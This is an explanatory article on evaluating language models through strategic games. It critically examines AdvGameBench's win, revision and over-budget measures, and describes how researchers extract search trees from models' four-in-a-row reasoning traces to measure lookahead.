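# Using strategic games to study how language models plan, revise and use limited resources

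## What game play records about a model's reasoning

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that writes text one token (roughly a short word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers have had these models play board games, card games and small war games for several years, at first mostly to see which model wins. More recent experiments use the same games to study how a model reaches its decisions, because software can log every step of play and check it against the rules.

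A record of each model's steps is useful when two models lose for different reasons. *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a tower defence game, in which one player buys soldiers to hold a field and the other sends attackers across it. A machine-gun soldier costs 400 coins, an anti-air soldier 175, a heavy shield 100 and a light shield 50. Suppose the budget is 1,000 coins. One model buys two machine-gun soldiers and two heavy shields for exactly 1,000, but it never considered that the opponent might send flying attackers, and it loses because it can't shoot them down. Another model foresees the flying attackers and buys two machine-gun soldiers, an anti-air soldier and a light shield, but these cost 1,025, and it forfeits the match for overspending. A table of win rates would show one loss for each model but not the reasons, which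 someone would need to know to improve either one.

### Planning, revision and resource limits

A model only produces text, so it needs other software, called a harness, to play a game. The harness shows the model the game, accepts its moves and returns feedback. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. Many recent models write at length before they answer, sometimes thousands of tokens, and this text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Here, "trace" on its own means any record of how a model reached a decision.

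Planning means choosing a move or strategy by considering its consequences. In Nim, for example, two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With heaps of three and five, the winning move is to take two from the larger. The heaps are then equal, so the player can copy every reply on the other heap and take the last counter. The move looks unremarkable until one considers the replies. Game researchers call one player's move a ply, so a move and its reply make two plies. They call the branching set of moves, replies and further moves a search tree.

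Revision means changing a belief, a move or a strategy. It can happen within a single decision, as when a chess player plans to take a knight, sees that a pawn guards it and picks another move. It can also follow feedback from the game, as when a model loses a round to flying attackers and buys an anti-air soldier for the next one. A change is not always an improvement. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) contains a strict test of whether feedback works at all. Once the harness records that a move failed, the model should become less likely to write that move again, and the feedback has backfired if the model becomes more likely to write it.

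A resource limit is a cap on what a player may use, such as game money, moves, time, tool calls or tokens. In the Chinese chess endgames in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026), a trial stops after 40 plies, and a model may try out at most eight plies of a line in advance.

### Why games, and what they leave out

The main advantage of using games is that researchers can check a model's answers without relying on opinion. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave four models the rules of 35 games in a formal logic language and asked them to write out the position that follows a given move or list every legal move. A simulator computed the correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the whole next position right about 96% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B did so 31%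 of the time. Llama's answers overlapped with the correct positions by 82% on average, but a player needs the whole position to be right. These scores don't measure strategy, so they help researchers distinguish a model that loses track of the pieces from one that tracks them correctly but chooses bad moves.

In small games, software can also grade each choice using minimax, an algorithm that follows every line of play to its end and assumes the best reply at each turn. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, count a move as optimal if minimax could have chosen it. They leave out positions where every legal move is optimal, since a model cannot choose wrongly there. On this measure, the small model GPT-5 nano played 88% of its tic-tac-toe moves optimally against a perfect opponent, and Gemini 3 Flash played 99.5% optimally.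 Because each move is graded separately, a model can lose a game and still have made mostly sound decisions.

Games also test how a model responds to an opponent. A model gets credit on a puzzle for naming a good move, but in a game it must then deal with the opponent's replies, including ones it did not expect, in a position that its own earlier mistakes may have weakened.

Win rates are also hard to interpret because they depend on the opponent. Rada and Lisý had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 play Connect Four. Each model won all ten games against a player that moved at random, but none of ten against Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method that rates moves by playing out many random continuations.

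Games have fixed goals and complete rules, whereas much of the difficulty in ordinary decisions is working out what the goal is and which facts matter. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge narrower gaps in their own set of games, which has no real-time play, no cooperation, and no way to tell which decision won or lost a match. That last gap is common. A game's result is exact, but it covers the whole game, so it doesn't show whether a single mistake on the third move decided it.

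### Four kinds of trace

The simplest record is a log of the strategies a model submits over several rounds and the result of each. Yuan and colleagues work mainly from such logs. A log shows what the model bought, whether it stayed within budget, what it changed after a defeat and whether the change helped, but not why the model made the change. The model may have worked out why it lost, or it may have changed its army at random and got lucky. Most models also vary somewhat from one run to the next, so a new strategy after a loss may not be a response to the loss.

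A model's written reasoning seems to show which moves it considered and what replies it expected. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, turned this text into search trees so they could count how many candidate moves a model considered and how many plies ahead it looked. Games automatically evaluate only the moves, so interpreting the text takes judgement. The researchers used GPT-5 to transcribe the reasoning and checked samples against human annotations. Access to reasoning is also limited. Only 14 of the 27 models in their tournament came with complete reasoning traces, because the companies behind proprietary models provide summaries that omit the intermediate steps.

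A larger doubt is whether the written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the decision. A model can write out a long line of play and then choose its move on other grounds. Chen and colleagues found signs of this, because the formula that best fitted the moves ignored everything beyond the first ply of the written tree. Researchers have to test for faithfulness separately, for example by ablation, which here means deleting part of the written reasoning and seeing whether the move changes.

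Tool calls are more structured. Chai and colleagues gave each model separate commands to make a real move, inspect the board, record a thought and simulate a line on a copy of the board. The simulator does not suggest moves. The model must enter the opponent's replies as well as its own moves, so each call records a specific prediction that the researchers can compare with what the opponent actually did. Most written remarks are harder to check. But the number of simulation calls is a poor measure of planning. Simulation made up 45% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's actions and 44% of DeepSeek V3.2's, but Gemini won 22.1% of its trials and DeepSeek won 0.3%. A model can also plan without calling the tool, in which case the log does not show that planning.

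The remaining kind of trace consists of the long lists of numbers that a model's layers compute as it processes a prompt. A researcher can train a simple predictor, called a probe, to read a fact about the game from these numbers. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained probes to predict facts that the players could not see, such as an opponent's card in a variant of poker or the odds with which an opponent chose between two actions. They also asked the models for these facts directly. The probe was more accurate than the model's own statement in four of five comparisons. The exception was a secret word in a party game, for which they had to use a cruder probe. These results suggest that a model can work out more about its opponent than it writes.

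The same study is good evidence that what the probe decodes is not necessarily what the model acts on. In repeated two-action games, the best response to the decoded estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of cases, so the model made poor use of information it had. Sobotka and colleagues then tested whether they could change the model's choice of action by pushing its internal numbers in the direction the probe had found, a technique called steering. In those games, the choice moved the intended way in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For one model playing poker, the figure was close to chance.

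Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, report an even clearer case from tic-tac-toe. They gave small trained models boards that could never arise in a legal game. Probes distinguished these boards from legal ones without error at every layer, but the models still made ordinary moves on them.

Internal readings also require a model whose weights are open to inspection. The companies that sell access to the strongest models do not expose their models' internal activity, so the evidence comes from smaller or older systems. A less demanding method is to read the probability that a model assigns to each possible move. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* uses this method to compare the probability of a failed move before and after the failure report. The comparison can reveal a shift even if the model's final move stays the same, but it does not explain the shift.

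### From rankings to steps

The first broad test suites scored models on results. *GTBench* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes ten well-known games, among them tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Nim, a small form of poker and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Its main score is the model's points minus its opponent's, divided by their combined points. A model that wins thirty of fifty matches and loses twenty scores (30 − 20) / 50, or 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1. *GTBench* also uses Elo ratings, the system used in chess. In the four board games without chance or hidden information, the models of the day scored about −1 against Monte Carlo tree search, losing nearly every match. In most of the games with chance or hidden information, they were roughly level with it.

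Duan and colleagues read 157 turns played by GPT-4 and sorted the mistakes by hand. In the largest group, 45.1%, GPT-4 stated a reasonable plan and then made a move that did not match it. For example, it would decide to block an attack at the front and then move a piece at the back. Failures to notice an immediate win or loss made up 33.3%. (The categories overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%.) This breakdown is more informative than the scores, but it covers only one model and a small sample.

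*GameBench* (Costarelli, Allen and colleagues, 2024) gives each player one overall rating across nine lesser-known games, chosen in the hope that models would have read little strategy advice about them. People rated highest, at 1.76. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, rated −0.89, below the −0.50 of a player that chose moves at random. Its rating rose to 0.16 when it was told to reason step by step before moving. Costarelli and colleagues attribute the −0.89 rating mostly to one game in which GPT-4 lost every match, and they question their own method of combining the games. They name the game as Sea Battle, but in their results the game in which GPT-4 scored zero is Air, Land, Sea. In either case, the overall rating alone does not show why GPT-4 ranked so low.

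Those findings describe models from 2024 and should not be applied to later ones. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), models that write out their reasoning won an average of 45.4% of their games against a random player, compared with 0.7% for models that do not. Rada and Lisý, who built on GTBench, found in 2026 that frontier models play Nim perfectly and tic-tac-toe almost perfectly but still lose to tree search at Connect Four. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) used software to generate new betting games with hidden cards, partly because a fixed set of games can't distinguish between models that have mastered it, and partly because of contamination, the presence of well-known games in training data. They could compute optimal play for 27 of these games, and the frontier models matched its value. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average across all 50 games, but its lead was small enough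 that three other models may be just as good.

In 2025, researchers began to grade the moves, corrections, budgets and predictions made during a game, as Yuan and colleagues did for spending and revision and Rada and Lisý did for single moves. Such process measures can separate the two losing models in the tower-defence example, but they need more scrutiny than a win rate because researchers must decide what counts as planning or as a correction. When judging these measures, it helps to know what the researchers logged, whether it drove the decision or merely accompanied it, and whether the measure would hold in another game. GPT-4's rating in GameBench shows why the last question matters, since one game out of nine was largely responsible for placing it below random play.

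## AdvGameBench: plans, corrections and budgets in three strategy games

The tower defence game in the opening example comes from AdvGameBench, a set of three strategy games that Yuan and colleagues presented in June 2025. They used it to compare 12 language models, including OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two of Alibaba's Qwen models.

Every model faced the same three opponents (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3), which makes the win rates easier to compare. These three were also among the 12 models tested, so they presumably played against copies of themselves. Play ran for five rounds. After each round the harness reported the outcome, and the model could keep its plan or submit a new one.

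### The three games

In all three AdvGameBench games, a model submits its whole plan before play begins. A simulator then runs the two sides' plans against each other. Neither model can intervene or respond to its opponent's moves during the match, so planning is more like picking a team than playing chess.

In the card battle, each side buys up to seven characters, which fight automatically until one side has none left. The side with more characters strikes first, so it can be worth filling the team with cheap ones. Each character also comes in a gold version, which costs three times as much and has twice the attack and health. Whether the gold version is worth buying depends on the character. A poison frog costs 2, has one point each of attack and health, and destroys anything it damages. A gold frog costs 6, but its extra attack is nearly worthless because one point of damage is already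 enough to destroy an opponent.

In the turn-based game, each side has three characters and chooses three skills for each of them within a spending limit. A character uses its skills in a fixed, repeating order, which affects how much damage they deal. For example, one fire skill puts four layers of burning on a target for two rounds, and another deals 40 points of damage plus 5 for each layer of burning. The second skill deals 60 points if the character has just used the first on the same target, but only 40 if it comes first.

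The tower defence field has five rows and eleven columns. The defender places soldiers on it, and the attacker's units, called demons, enter from the right and walk left. The defender loses if any demon reaches the left edge. Yuan and colleagues list a price for every unit but no total budget, so this example again assumes that each side has 1,000 coins. It also assumes that soldiers shoot only along their own row.

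A defending model might spend its whole budget on one rifle soldier for each row, at 200 coins each. Each soldier deals two points of damage per second, and most demons take about 14 seconds to cross the field, so a soldier can deal about 28 points of damage to the demons in its row. Suppose the attacker has bought four great demons, which cost 175 coins and have 20 points of health each, and one flying demon for 200 coins. The rifle soldiers kill the great demons in about ten seconds, but their bullets can't hurt the flying demon. It passes over the soldier in its row and reaches the left edge, so the defender loses.

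The model now has to work out what to change before it next defends. It could replace the rifle soldier in the flying demon's row with an anti-air soldier, which costs 175 coins and brings the total to 975. The same attack would then fail, because the anti-air soldier deals one point of damage per second and the flying demon has ten points of health. If the model put the anti-air soldier in a different row, the attack would succeed again. Keeping all five rifle soldiers and adding an anti-air soldier would cost 1,175 coins, and the model would forfeit. An anti-air soldier in every row would cost 875 coins, but most rows would then be too weak to stop a great demon.

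### The five measures

Yuan and colleagues calculate five main measures from these matches:

- The win rate is the share of matches that a model wins. Breaking a rule counts as a loss.
- The over-correction risk rate is the share of occasions on which a model submits a new plan straight after negative feedback.
- The correction success rate is the share of those new plans that improve the result, either by turning a loss into a win or by removing a rule violation.
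- The improvement slope is the trend in the model's results over repeated rounds.
- The over-budget rate is the share of turns in which the model's plan costs more than the limit.

For example, suppose a model plays 20 rounds, wins 12 and loses eight, two of them by overspending. It submits a new plan after six of the losses, and three of the new plans succeed. Its win rate is 60%, its over-correction risk rate is 6/8, or 75%, its correction success rate is 3/6, or 50%, and its over-budget rate is 2/20, or 10%.

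Yuan and colleagues measure planning by the win rate in the first round, before any feedback, and by the improvement slope. Both numbers are calculated from results alone, without examining the plans, though they may well reflect how good the plans are.

### Results

OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest win rate, 74.7%, and the highest correction success rate, 78.6%. Qwen-Plus had the lowest win rate, 25.6%, and the highest over-correction risk rate, 81.6%.

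| Model | Win rate (%) | Over-correction risk rate (%) | Correction success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 74.7 | 24.5 | 78.6 |
| o3 | 74.2 | 40.0 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.7 | 48.4 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.5 | 65.7 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 70.4 | 52.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.5 | 77.7 | 61.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.7 | 79.4 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.9 | 80.0 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.1 | 78.4 | 35.2 |
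| Gemini 2 Flash | 34.4 | 76.8 | 27.1 |
| Qwen-Max | 30.5 | 48.9 | 16.9 |
| Qwen-Plus | 25.6 | 81.6 | 24.3 |

The top two models, o3-mini and o3, had almost the same overall win rate. Nearly all the win rates are consistent with each model playing 120 rounds of each game, which would mean o3-mini won 269 of its 360 rounds and o3 won 267. o3 did better in tower defence and the card battle, but o3-mini finished ahead overall because it won 86.7% of its turn-based rounds, compared with 70.0% for o3. Other models varied even more from game to game. DeepSeek-R1, for example, won 80.0% of its turn-based rounds but only 49.2% of its card battles.

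DeepSeek-R1 also had the best start, winning 75.0% of its first rounds, but its win rate then declined. Both o3 and o3-mini started at 58.3% and improved. Yuan and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 plans rigidly and that the two OpenAI models plan flexibly. That could be right, but luck could also explain at least part of the decline. The best of 12 first-round scores is probably partly due to luck, which doesn't carry over to later rounds.

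The improvement also may not have been steady. The slope for o3-mini is +0.041, or about four percentage points per round. A steady rise of that size from 58.3% would give an average of 66.5% over five rounds, well below the 74.7% in the table. Either o3-mini made most of its gain right after the first round, or the first-round figure covers a different set of matches from the table. A single early jump would suggest that the model fixed one problem and then stopped improving.

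### Overspending and losing

Models that went over budget more often tended to win less often. This was the strongest relationship in the study, with a correlation of −0.95 on a scale from −1 to 1. o3 and o3-mini never exceeded a budget, while Qwen-Plus did so in about half of its turns and Qwen-Max in about 45%. Yuan and colleagues describe keeping to the budget as a leading indicator of success.

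Some of this correlation follows from the rules, because a model that overspends forfeits the match. A model that overspends in half its rounds can't win more than the other half, however clever its plans are. The study would have found a negative correlation even if spending were unrelated to strategic ability. The two Qwen models also strongly influence the result, since most of the others stayed within budget in more than 80% of their turns.

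A rough calculation separates the two effects for Qwen-Plus. If each turn corresponds to one round, it stayed within budget in about half its rounds and won 25.6% of all rounds, so it won about half of the rounds in which it stayed within budget. The same calculation gives about 55% for Qwen-Max. Both rates are ordinary, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall win rate. Anyone trying to improve the Qwen models at these games should probably have worked on their arithmetic, or whatever else made them ignore the limit, before their tactics. The over-budget rate is therefore useful, even though the −0.95 correlation is not good evidence that careful spending and good strategy go together. A test of that would compare each model's over-budget rate with its win rate in only the rounds where it stayed within budget.

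### Revising too much, or just revising

The over-correction risk rate has a misleading name, because it counts every new plan that follows negative feedback, whether the change was excessive, sensible or too small. In the tower defence example, a model that puts an anti-air soldier in the right row raises its rate by as much as a model that puts one in the wrong row or overspends. Only a model that resubmits the five rifle soldiers keeps its rate down. But revising after a loss is usually reasonable, because the simulator is deterministic and a losing plan will lose again unless the opponent changes something.

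The table shows little sign that good models revise more or less often than bad ones. GPT-4.1 and Qwen-Plus revised at nearly the same rate, 79.4% and 81.6%, but GPT-4.1 won twice as often. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Max both revised after a little under half of their failures, but DeepSeek-R1's new plans succeeded 63.3% of the time and Qwen-Max's only 16.9%.

Yuan and colleagues find that models that revise more tend to win less, with a correlation of −0.47, but they acknowledge that this is not statistically significant. The p-value is 0.13, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would appear about 13% of the time if revising and winning were unrelated. The correlations between revision and the improvement slope, and between revision and overspending, are not significant either. Twelve models are too few to establish a moderate relationship, because the result is compatible with anything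 from a very strong negative correlation, around −0.8, to a weak positive one.

Recalculated from the averages in the table, the correlation between revising and winning is stronger, at −0.63, with a p-value of about 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But this result depends on o3-mini, which revised far less than any other model and won slightly more. Without o3-mini, the correlation falls to −0.51 and the p-value rises to about 0.11. Even a solid correlation would not establish the cause, since a model that understands the game better might both win more and need to change its plans less often.

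A measure of over-correction should count only changes that do some harm. *CyberCorrect* (2026), a study of self-correction in which GPT-4 answers arithmetic and logic questions, has an "overshoot rate" that counts only the tasks in which a correction made things worse by more than a set margin. The study also counts oscillation, when a model changes its answer and then changes it back. Both measures could also be used in games. For instance, a simulator could automatically detect overshoot when a player's correction turns a narrow loss into a heavy one.

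Yuan and colleagues define two measures of this kind in an appendix but report no results for them. The first scores how similar the new plan is to the old one. Part of this score can be the number of choices the two plans share, divided by the number of distinct choices across both. If a model replaces one of five rifle soldiers, the plans share four of six placements, which gives 0.67, and replacing all five gives zero. The second measure counts a revision as constructive if it leaves the model in a better position, judged for example by the health of its remaining units, even if the model still loses. Together, the measures could distinguish a model that makes small, useful changes from one that discards a nearly successful plan.

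The main results do not include this distinction. Yuan and colleagues also combine the five measures in a chart where a low over-correction risk rate counts as a strength, so a model gets credit for revising less even if it should have revised more.

### Does correction success measure correction?

The correction success rate depends on what happened after the change, so it looks like a better measure. Yuan and colleagues say it isolates how well a model recovers from failure, but in the table it closely follows the win rate. The two rates are within six percentage points of each other for nine of the 12 models, and their correlation across all 12 is 0.96.

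We would expect this if the revisions contributed nothing. Suppose a model wins three quarters of its rounds, with luck and the opponent's choices deciding which ones, and responds to each loss by writing a new plan that is, on average, no better or worse than its others. It will win about three quarters of the rounds that follow a loss, so its correction success rate will be about 75%. A weak model that does the same will have a low rate, although neither model has learned anything from its losses.

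The real models may have learned something. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correction success rate is nine points above its win rate, which might be a sign of learning, but Qwen-Max's is almost 14 points below. The measure also counts removing a rule violation as a success, so it isn't simply the chance of winning the next round. Still, a high correction success rate is not evidence of skill at correction without a comparison, and the obvious one is the same model's results after losses where it kept its plan. If o3-mini recovered much more often when it revised than when it didn't, that would strongly support the claim that its revisions were well chosen.

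### Fourteen corrections

Another problem is that o3-mini seldom revised, so its correction success rate of 78.6% comes from very few cases and is imprecise. Yuan and colleagues give percentages without the counts behind them. The counts below are reconstructed by finding whole numbers that fit the percentages for each game.

| Game | Occasions of negative feedback | New plans submitted | Successful new plans |
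|---|---|---|---|
| Tower defence | 27 | 7 | 4 |
| Card battle | 19 | 6 | 6 |
| Turn-based game | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 57 | 14 | 11 |

In tower defence, for example, 7/27 is 25.9% and 4/7 is 57.1%, which match the published rates. The totals also match, at about 24.5% for 14/57 and 78.6% for 11/14. o3-mini's win rates rule out larger counts with the same percentages in all three games. In tower defence, for instance, 14 new plans on 54 occasions would also give 25.9%, but the win rate implies only 44 losses, too few for 54 occasions to revise.

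If the reconstruction is right, the best correction record in the study is 11 successes in 14 attempts. Only one of those attempts came from the turn-based game, and it succeeded, so the paper's table shows a 100% success rate for that game.

The usual way to estimate how much luck could have affected such a number is to calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that should capture the true rate 95% of the time. The standard textbook formula relies on the central limit theorem, a result about averages of large samples. For 11 out of 14, it gives a range from 57% to slightly over 100%, which is impossible. For one successful correction out of one, it gives a range of zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

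*Don't use the CLT in LLM evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this is a general problem with small tests of language models. The researchers simulated 80,000 sets of test results, each with between 3 and 100 questions and a known true success rate, and checked how often different kinds of interval contained that rate. In small samples, the textbook intervals missed it far too often. The researchers recommend alternatives including the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula that can't go below 0% or above 100%.

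The 95% Wilson interval for o3-mini's 11 out of 14 is about 52% to 92%. The rates for o3 (73.7%) and DeepSeek-R1 (63.3%) are well inside that interval, so the study can't establish that o3-mini corrects itself better than either of them. It probably does support the claim that o3-mini corrects itself better than the Qwen models, whose rates are below 25%. For the single correction in the turn-based game, the Wilson interval is 21% to 100%.

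Even these ranges may be too narrow, because they are calculated as if each correction were independent. The corrections came from repeated rounds against three opponents, and a change that works once against GPT-4o may work again for the same reason. Bowyer and colleagues warn that clustered results like these need a method that accounts for the clustering.

### Numbers that disagree, and the peashooter

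The study reports several figures inconsistently. The total number of rounds is 4,320 in the abstract, which matches 12 models playing 120 rounds of each of three games, but 4,752 in the discussion. o3-mini's over-correction risk rate is 24.5% in the main table but 49.3% in the text beside it. The correlation between revision frequency and correction success is −0.51 in the abstract but −0.34 in one of the results sections. Calculating it from the averages in the table gives −0.51, so that is probably correct. The −0.34 is identical to the correlation for the improvement slope and may be a copying error.

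Two of the average win rates are also wrong, or at least inconsistent with the per-game rates next to them. Gemini 2.5 Flash's win rates in the three games range from 58.1% to 60.0%, but its listed average is 62.5%. GPT-4o's listed average of 58.6% is lower than its rate in any of the three games.

Yuan and colleagues may have updated some of their data and left older figures in the text. Their methods section describes matches between all pairs of models, but the results come from matches against three fixed opponents. Twelve models make 132 pairs if the order of play matters, and 4,752 is an exact multiple of 132, so the larger total may belong to the all-pairs design, though this explanation is a guess. None of the discrepancies changes the broad ranking, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences. The 49.3% figure, if correct, would also halve the gap between o3-mini and the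 most frequent revisers.

Readers could resolve such questions easily if they had the raw records. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a later evaluation, also had errors in its first release. Its second version contains corrections based on the original model responses, and a public archive holds the transcripts of all 1,855 games and a record of which moves were valid.

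In the tower defence logs, several models frequently wrote "peashooter", although the instructions called all the defending units soldiers and never used that word. A peashooter is a shooting plant in *Plants vs. Zombies*, a tower defence game in which zombies walk from right to left along the rows of a lawn. The models had evidently connected the test game with it.

Yuan and colleagues rechecked the logs and concluded that the word "peashooter" did not come from a failure of reasoning. That seems fair, since a model can misname a soldier and still put it in the right place. But the word counts against another of their claims. They had changed the designs of familiar games to keep models from using remembered strategies, and they write that this prevents any reliance on "latent familiarity with existing game patterns". A model that writes "peashooter" has some of that familiarity. It might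 also remember that every row needs a shooter and that shields belong in front, advice that works equally well with soldiers. We can't tell from the logs how much this helped, or whether it helped some models more than others. It might even have hurt a model that planned around the plant's abilities instead of the soldier's.

### What holds up

The basic design is still good. Yuan and colleagues had software judge every plan, had the models switch between attacking and defending, and tested both orders of play. A study that used only one order would have misjudged GPT-4o, whose win rate was 21.7 percentage points lower when it went first than when it went second, and Gemini 2 Flash, whose win rate was 13.2 points higher when it went first.

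The most informative result is probably that the Qwen models lost many matches because they couldn't stay within a budget. The evidence about revision is much weaker. Some models revised often and lost often, but the study doesn't measure whether they revised too much, and the correction success rate adds little information beyond the win rate.

The ranking is out of date. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the three fixed opponents, in October 2025. OpenAI plans to shut down o3 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4o, another opponent, on 14 January 2027. Newer models have replaced all of them, but the experiment can't be repeated exactly with the newer models. Yuan and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies from run to run, to 0.3 for every model, and Anthropic's current models no longer accept that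 setting. The games would be easier to reuse because the appendix lists the rules, units and prices in detail. But anyone rebuilding them would have to choose the budgets, and a tighter or looser limit could change how often models overspend.

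## Four-in-a-row: how far ahead models look, and whether it matters

AdvGameBench measures planning from match results alone. In a May 2026 study, Chen and colleagues tested whether models' moves depend on the lookahead in their written reasoning, and found that lookahead beyond the first ply seemed to have very little influence.

Four-in-a-row is like Connect Four without gravity. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game suits this kind of study because every imagined move is a pair of coordinates. It is also less common online than chess, so models are less likely to have memorised good play. Psychologists had already studied how people plan in it.

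Chen and colleagues ran a tournament of 27 models in which every pair played four games, 1,404 in all. On each turn, the harness gave the model the rules and the current board as a line of text, where "1WBB5" is a row with one empty square, a white piece, two black pieces and five more empty squares. The 14 models with complete reasoning traces produced 9,696 traces over 1,092 games.

### Turning a trace into a search tree

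In a typical trace, the model describes the board, tries a move, drops it and returns to it later. Chen and colleagues gave each trace to GPT-5 and asked it to list every move the playing model had considered, with each reply nested under the move it answered.

Suppose a model writes that it could play at (2,4), that the opponent might then reply at (1,3) or (2,2), and that it could instead start with (0,3). GPT-5 should return a tree with two first moves, one with two replies under it and one with none. The tree's breadth is the number of first moves, here two, and its depth is the length of its longest line, here two plies.

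GPT-5 had to ignore vague remarks, such as a plan to play "near the center", unless the trace named the squares. It also had to separate imagined moves from descriptions of the board, which simpler software can't do. When Chen and colleagues wrote a program to pick out every coordinate, it found an average of 18.1 per trace, while a human annotator found only 6.3 imagined moves. (The Chinese chess study avoids this problem, because its models enter their lookahead as tool calls.)

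To check GPT-5's work, an annotator transcribed 140 traces by hand, ten from each model. GPT-5's tree had the same depth as the annotator's in 98.6% of traces and the same breadth in 87.9%. The two trees were identical in 75.0%, and the typical mismatch was a single move.

If GPT-5 tended to miss deep moves, the models would look more short-sighted than they are. GPT-5 did make more mistakes deeper in the tree, recovering 97.3% of the annotator's first moves but 83.7% of those at the fourth ply. However, it added about as many wrong moves as it left out, so its total of 158 moves at the third ply and beyond was close to the annotator's 164. The extraction seems good enough to support conclusions about depth.

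### Rules for choosing a move

A search tree shows what a model considered but not how it chose its move. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote several rules for choosing a move from a tree and tested which best predicted the models' actual moves.

All the rules use the same heuristic, a formula that scores a position *s* without looking ahead:

h(s) = w₀ (D − D′) + Σ wᵢ (C Nᵢ − C′ Nᵢ′)

D is higher when the model's pieces are closer to the centre, and Nᵢ is the number of times the model has pattern *i* on the board. D′ and Nᵢ′ are the same quantities for the opponent. The sum covers four patterns: two adjacent pieces, two pieces with a gap, three in a row and four in a row. A pattern counts only if the opponent isn't blocking the line. The weights w₀ and wᵢ set how much each feature matters. C and C′ adjust for whose turn it is by multiplying the pattern counts of the player about to move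 by a fitted number and the other player's by 1.

For example, suppose an adjacent pair is worth 1 and three in a row is worth 4, ignoring the centre and the turn adjustment. The model has a pair in one column, and the opponent has a pair elsewhere. Move A adds a third piece to the column, so the position scores 4 − 1 = 3. Move B makes a second pair instead, so the position scores 2 − 1 = 1.

In its trace, the model considers two replies to move A. If the opponent blocks the column, the three pieces there are worthless and the score falls to 0 − 1 = −1. If the opponent makes another pair instead, the score is 4 − 2 = 2. The model considers no replies to move B.

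The myopic rule scores each first move by the position right after it and ignores the rest of the tree:

V(s) = h(s)

Move A therefore scores 3 and move B scores 1.

The full-tree rule uses minimax, but only on the lines that appear in the trace. It starts at the ends of the tree and works back, taking the highest score where the model is to move and the lowest where the opponent is:

- V(s) = h(s) if the trace goes no further than *s*
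- V(s) = max V(s′) if the model is to move
- V(s) = min V(s′) if the opponent is to move

Here s′ stands for each next position in the trace. The opponent would block the column, so move A is worth −1. Move B is still worth 1, so it is now the better move.

The discounted rule mixes the two. When the opponent is to move, it is:

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ min V(s′)

When it is the model's turn, the formula uses max instead of min. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later positions count. The rule matches the myopic rule when γ is 0 and the full-tree rule when γ is 1. In the example, move A is worth 3 − 4γ, so the two moves tie when γ is 0.5.

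As a baseline, Chen and colleagues also included a no-tree rule, which applies the heuristic to every legal move, including those that don't appear in the trace.

Players don't always make the move with the highest score, so each rule converts its scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

P(move i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σ exp(Vⱼ)

The sum in the denominator covers all candidate moves. Under the myopic rule, the probability of move A is e³ / (e³ + e¹), or 0.88. Under the full-tree rule, it is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e¹), or 0.12, so the model would probably play move B. Chen and colleagues fitted the weights separately for each model and each rule, choosing the values that made the model's actual moves as probable as possible.

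### Depth, breadth and winning

The models didn't look far ahead. Their average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies across models, with a mean of 1.78. The hand-annotated traces contained 800 first moves but only 186 replies to them, so the models considered no reply to at least three quarters of their candidate moves.

Models with larger search trees won more often, both overall and within families such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Since broad trees also tended to be deep, Chen and colleagues used a regression to separate the two. Breadth predicted the win rate (p = 0.0025), but depth did not significantly improve the prediction once breadth was included (p = 0.82).

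This is reasonable evidence that breadth is associated with winning, but weaker evidence that depth doesn't help. The regression has only 14 data points, and most of the models searched to similarly shallow depths, so it could easily miss a modest benefit from depth. Better players might also notice more good candidate moves, which would make breadth partly a result of skill.

A comparison within one model avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B played at both medium and high reasoning effort. At high effort it used more tokens, produced larger trees and won more games. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that search improves play, since everything else about the model was the same. The comparison does show that more reasoning helps, but a model that uses more tokens may also read the board more carefully or check for threats twice, and either could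 explain the extra wins.

### How deep do people look?

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied the same game and estimated that people plan four to six plies ahead, compared with 1.78 plies in the models' traces.

The two numbers measure slightly different things. People don't write out their reasoning as they play, so van Opheusden and colleagues had to infer depth from the players' moves. They wrote a program that searches a tree and sometimes overlooks a pattern on the board, found the settings that best reproduced each person's play, and measured how far ahead the program looked with those settings.

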